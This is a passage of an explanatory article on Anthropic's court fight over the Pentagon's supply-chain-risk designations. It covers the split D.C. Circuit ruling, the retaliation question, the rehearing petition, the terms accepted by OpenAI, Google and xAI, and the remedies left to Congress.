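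Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion on the second law. He reasoned that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" its design and operation. According to Anthropic's later petition, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, on this view, training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic never touched the model again.

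The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before a designation, but called the error harmless. It found that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break to a slow review of every system that used Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's summary, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, because the phrase ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The National Law Review gives its own example of a software company whose ability to cut off customers who don't pay could count as a risk of "denying" the government access.

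Henderson's argument about the consequences is stronger. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's definition could cover all of them, and officials would decide which ones to designate. The definition would also create a problem for law-following AI, the proposal to train government systems to refuse illegal orders. A developer that built such a system would be controlling what the product does, and a good motive would be no defence. The Pentagon would still have to show that national security required the exclusion, but the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to Hegseth on that question.

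### Retaliation or a failed negotiation?

The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for what they say. The main question is whether the Pentagon would have treated Anthropic the same way if the company had refused quietly.

The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that Anthropic lost its place because it rejected a contract term, rather than because of Amodei's advocacy. He had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and the Pentagon kept negotiating after he published essays calling for limits.

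Lin thought the public criticism had prompted the government to act. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, and the government had consistently praised Claude. The memorandum attributed the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers also said they feared hidden changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Lin inferred from this that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February wouldn't have protected the company.

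Lin also relied on the timing, since the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. That is weak evidence, because the statement was also the refusal and the deadline was the next day. The breadth of the punishment is stronger evidence, because a department that only wanted dependable software did not need to stop the Treasury from using Claude or forbid a contractor from buying it for unrelated work.

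The appeals court was reviewing only the narrower designation, which concerns the Pentagon's own supply chain. Both courts could be right about the measures they reviewed, because the government could have punished a critic through its posts and protected its supply chain through the narrower designation. But Hegseth issued both designations on the same day and on the same factual record, so it is hard to believe the motives were entirely separate.

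### The case since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* by Foretek (2026).

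The full court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case. The prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

In California, Lin's permanent injunction remained in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal, but the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case when it compared the two rulings. The sides hadn't announced a settlement either. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

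The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but it can't stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. The boundary is unclear in practice. For example, a contractor may not know whether a payroll program that runs on Claude counts as part of its defence work, and some may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

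OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract language it published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an added clause under which the models "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers.

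The clause on weapons mostly restates rules the Pentagon already had. Directive 3000.09 permits some fully autonomous weapons after a review, so a weapon that passed could comply with the contract. OpenAI said its agreement fixed the rules as they stood when it signed. If so, the rewrite of the directive that Trump has ordered would not change the rules in the contract.

The clause on surveillance goes further, because buying the data is legal. If it means what it appears to, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a limit similar to one it had refused to give Anthropic, which lends some support to Lin's view that the punishment wasn't only about the terms. But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap, because an agency could search for foreign spies and say it had picked up Americans' records by accident.

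Amodei at first dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that leaked to the press. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views. He also noted that OpenAI itself had later called the announcement of the deal confusing.

Other companies gave the Pentagon more of what it wanted. According to press reports, xAI accepted "all lawful use" in February. Google reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose", in a classified contract that discouraged the two disputed uses but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

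### The supplier as watcher

Anthropic's refusal limited how the Pentagon could use Claude, but there is no evidence that it limited the Pentagon's activities overall. Michael said in November that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities", and it had other suppliers for those.

The refusal did inform the public. Contract talks are usually private, so few people outside the industry would otherwise have known that the Pentagon was demanding "any lawful use", or how much surveillance the law allows.

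Anthropic could also afford to refuse. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to the Romanian news report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in Adevărul. That is about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. The company had told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than 100 worried business customers had contacted it, but it survived. A contractor that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income would have had to give in. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

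### What the judges were not asked

The courts reduced the punishment considerably. Lin stopped the government-wide ban within a month, and when she examined the record, she exposed a security claim that the government then abandoned. Judges can evidently check an executive's reasons when they get to see them. The D.C. Circuit was more cautious and refused in April to suspend the second designation, because it didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

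The lawsuits were about how the government had treated a company, so the judges ruled on free speech, fair procedure and procurement law. Neither court decided whether mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare would be lawful, and nobody under surveillance was a party. Under a contract for "any lawful use", the Pentagon's own lawyers therefore decide first what is lawful. Anyone challenging their judgment would probably have to prove that the government had watched them in particular, which the plaintiffs of 2013 could not do.

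Congress had even less of a role. The law required Hegseth to notify several committees of the first designation but gave them no vote. He notified them, but his letters didn't describe what milder measures he had considered.

Late in 2026 the president also made it harder for Congress to get information from federal contractors. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* carries a notice that Trump directed them to tell the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to coordinate with it on the requests. An AI company that wanted to tell a Senate committee how an agency was using its model would have to alert the administration first.

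Congress still has the most direct remedies. It could amend the second of the two procurement laws to require hostile intent, which Henderson thought the law already required. It could also write Anthropic's two restrictions into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude the uses they prohibit, whichever company supplied the model.
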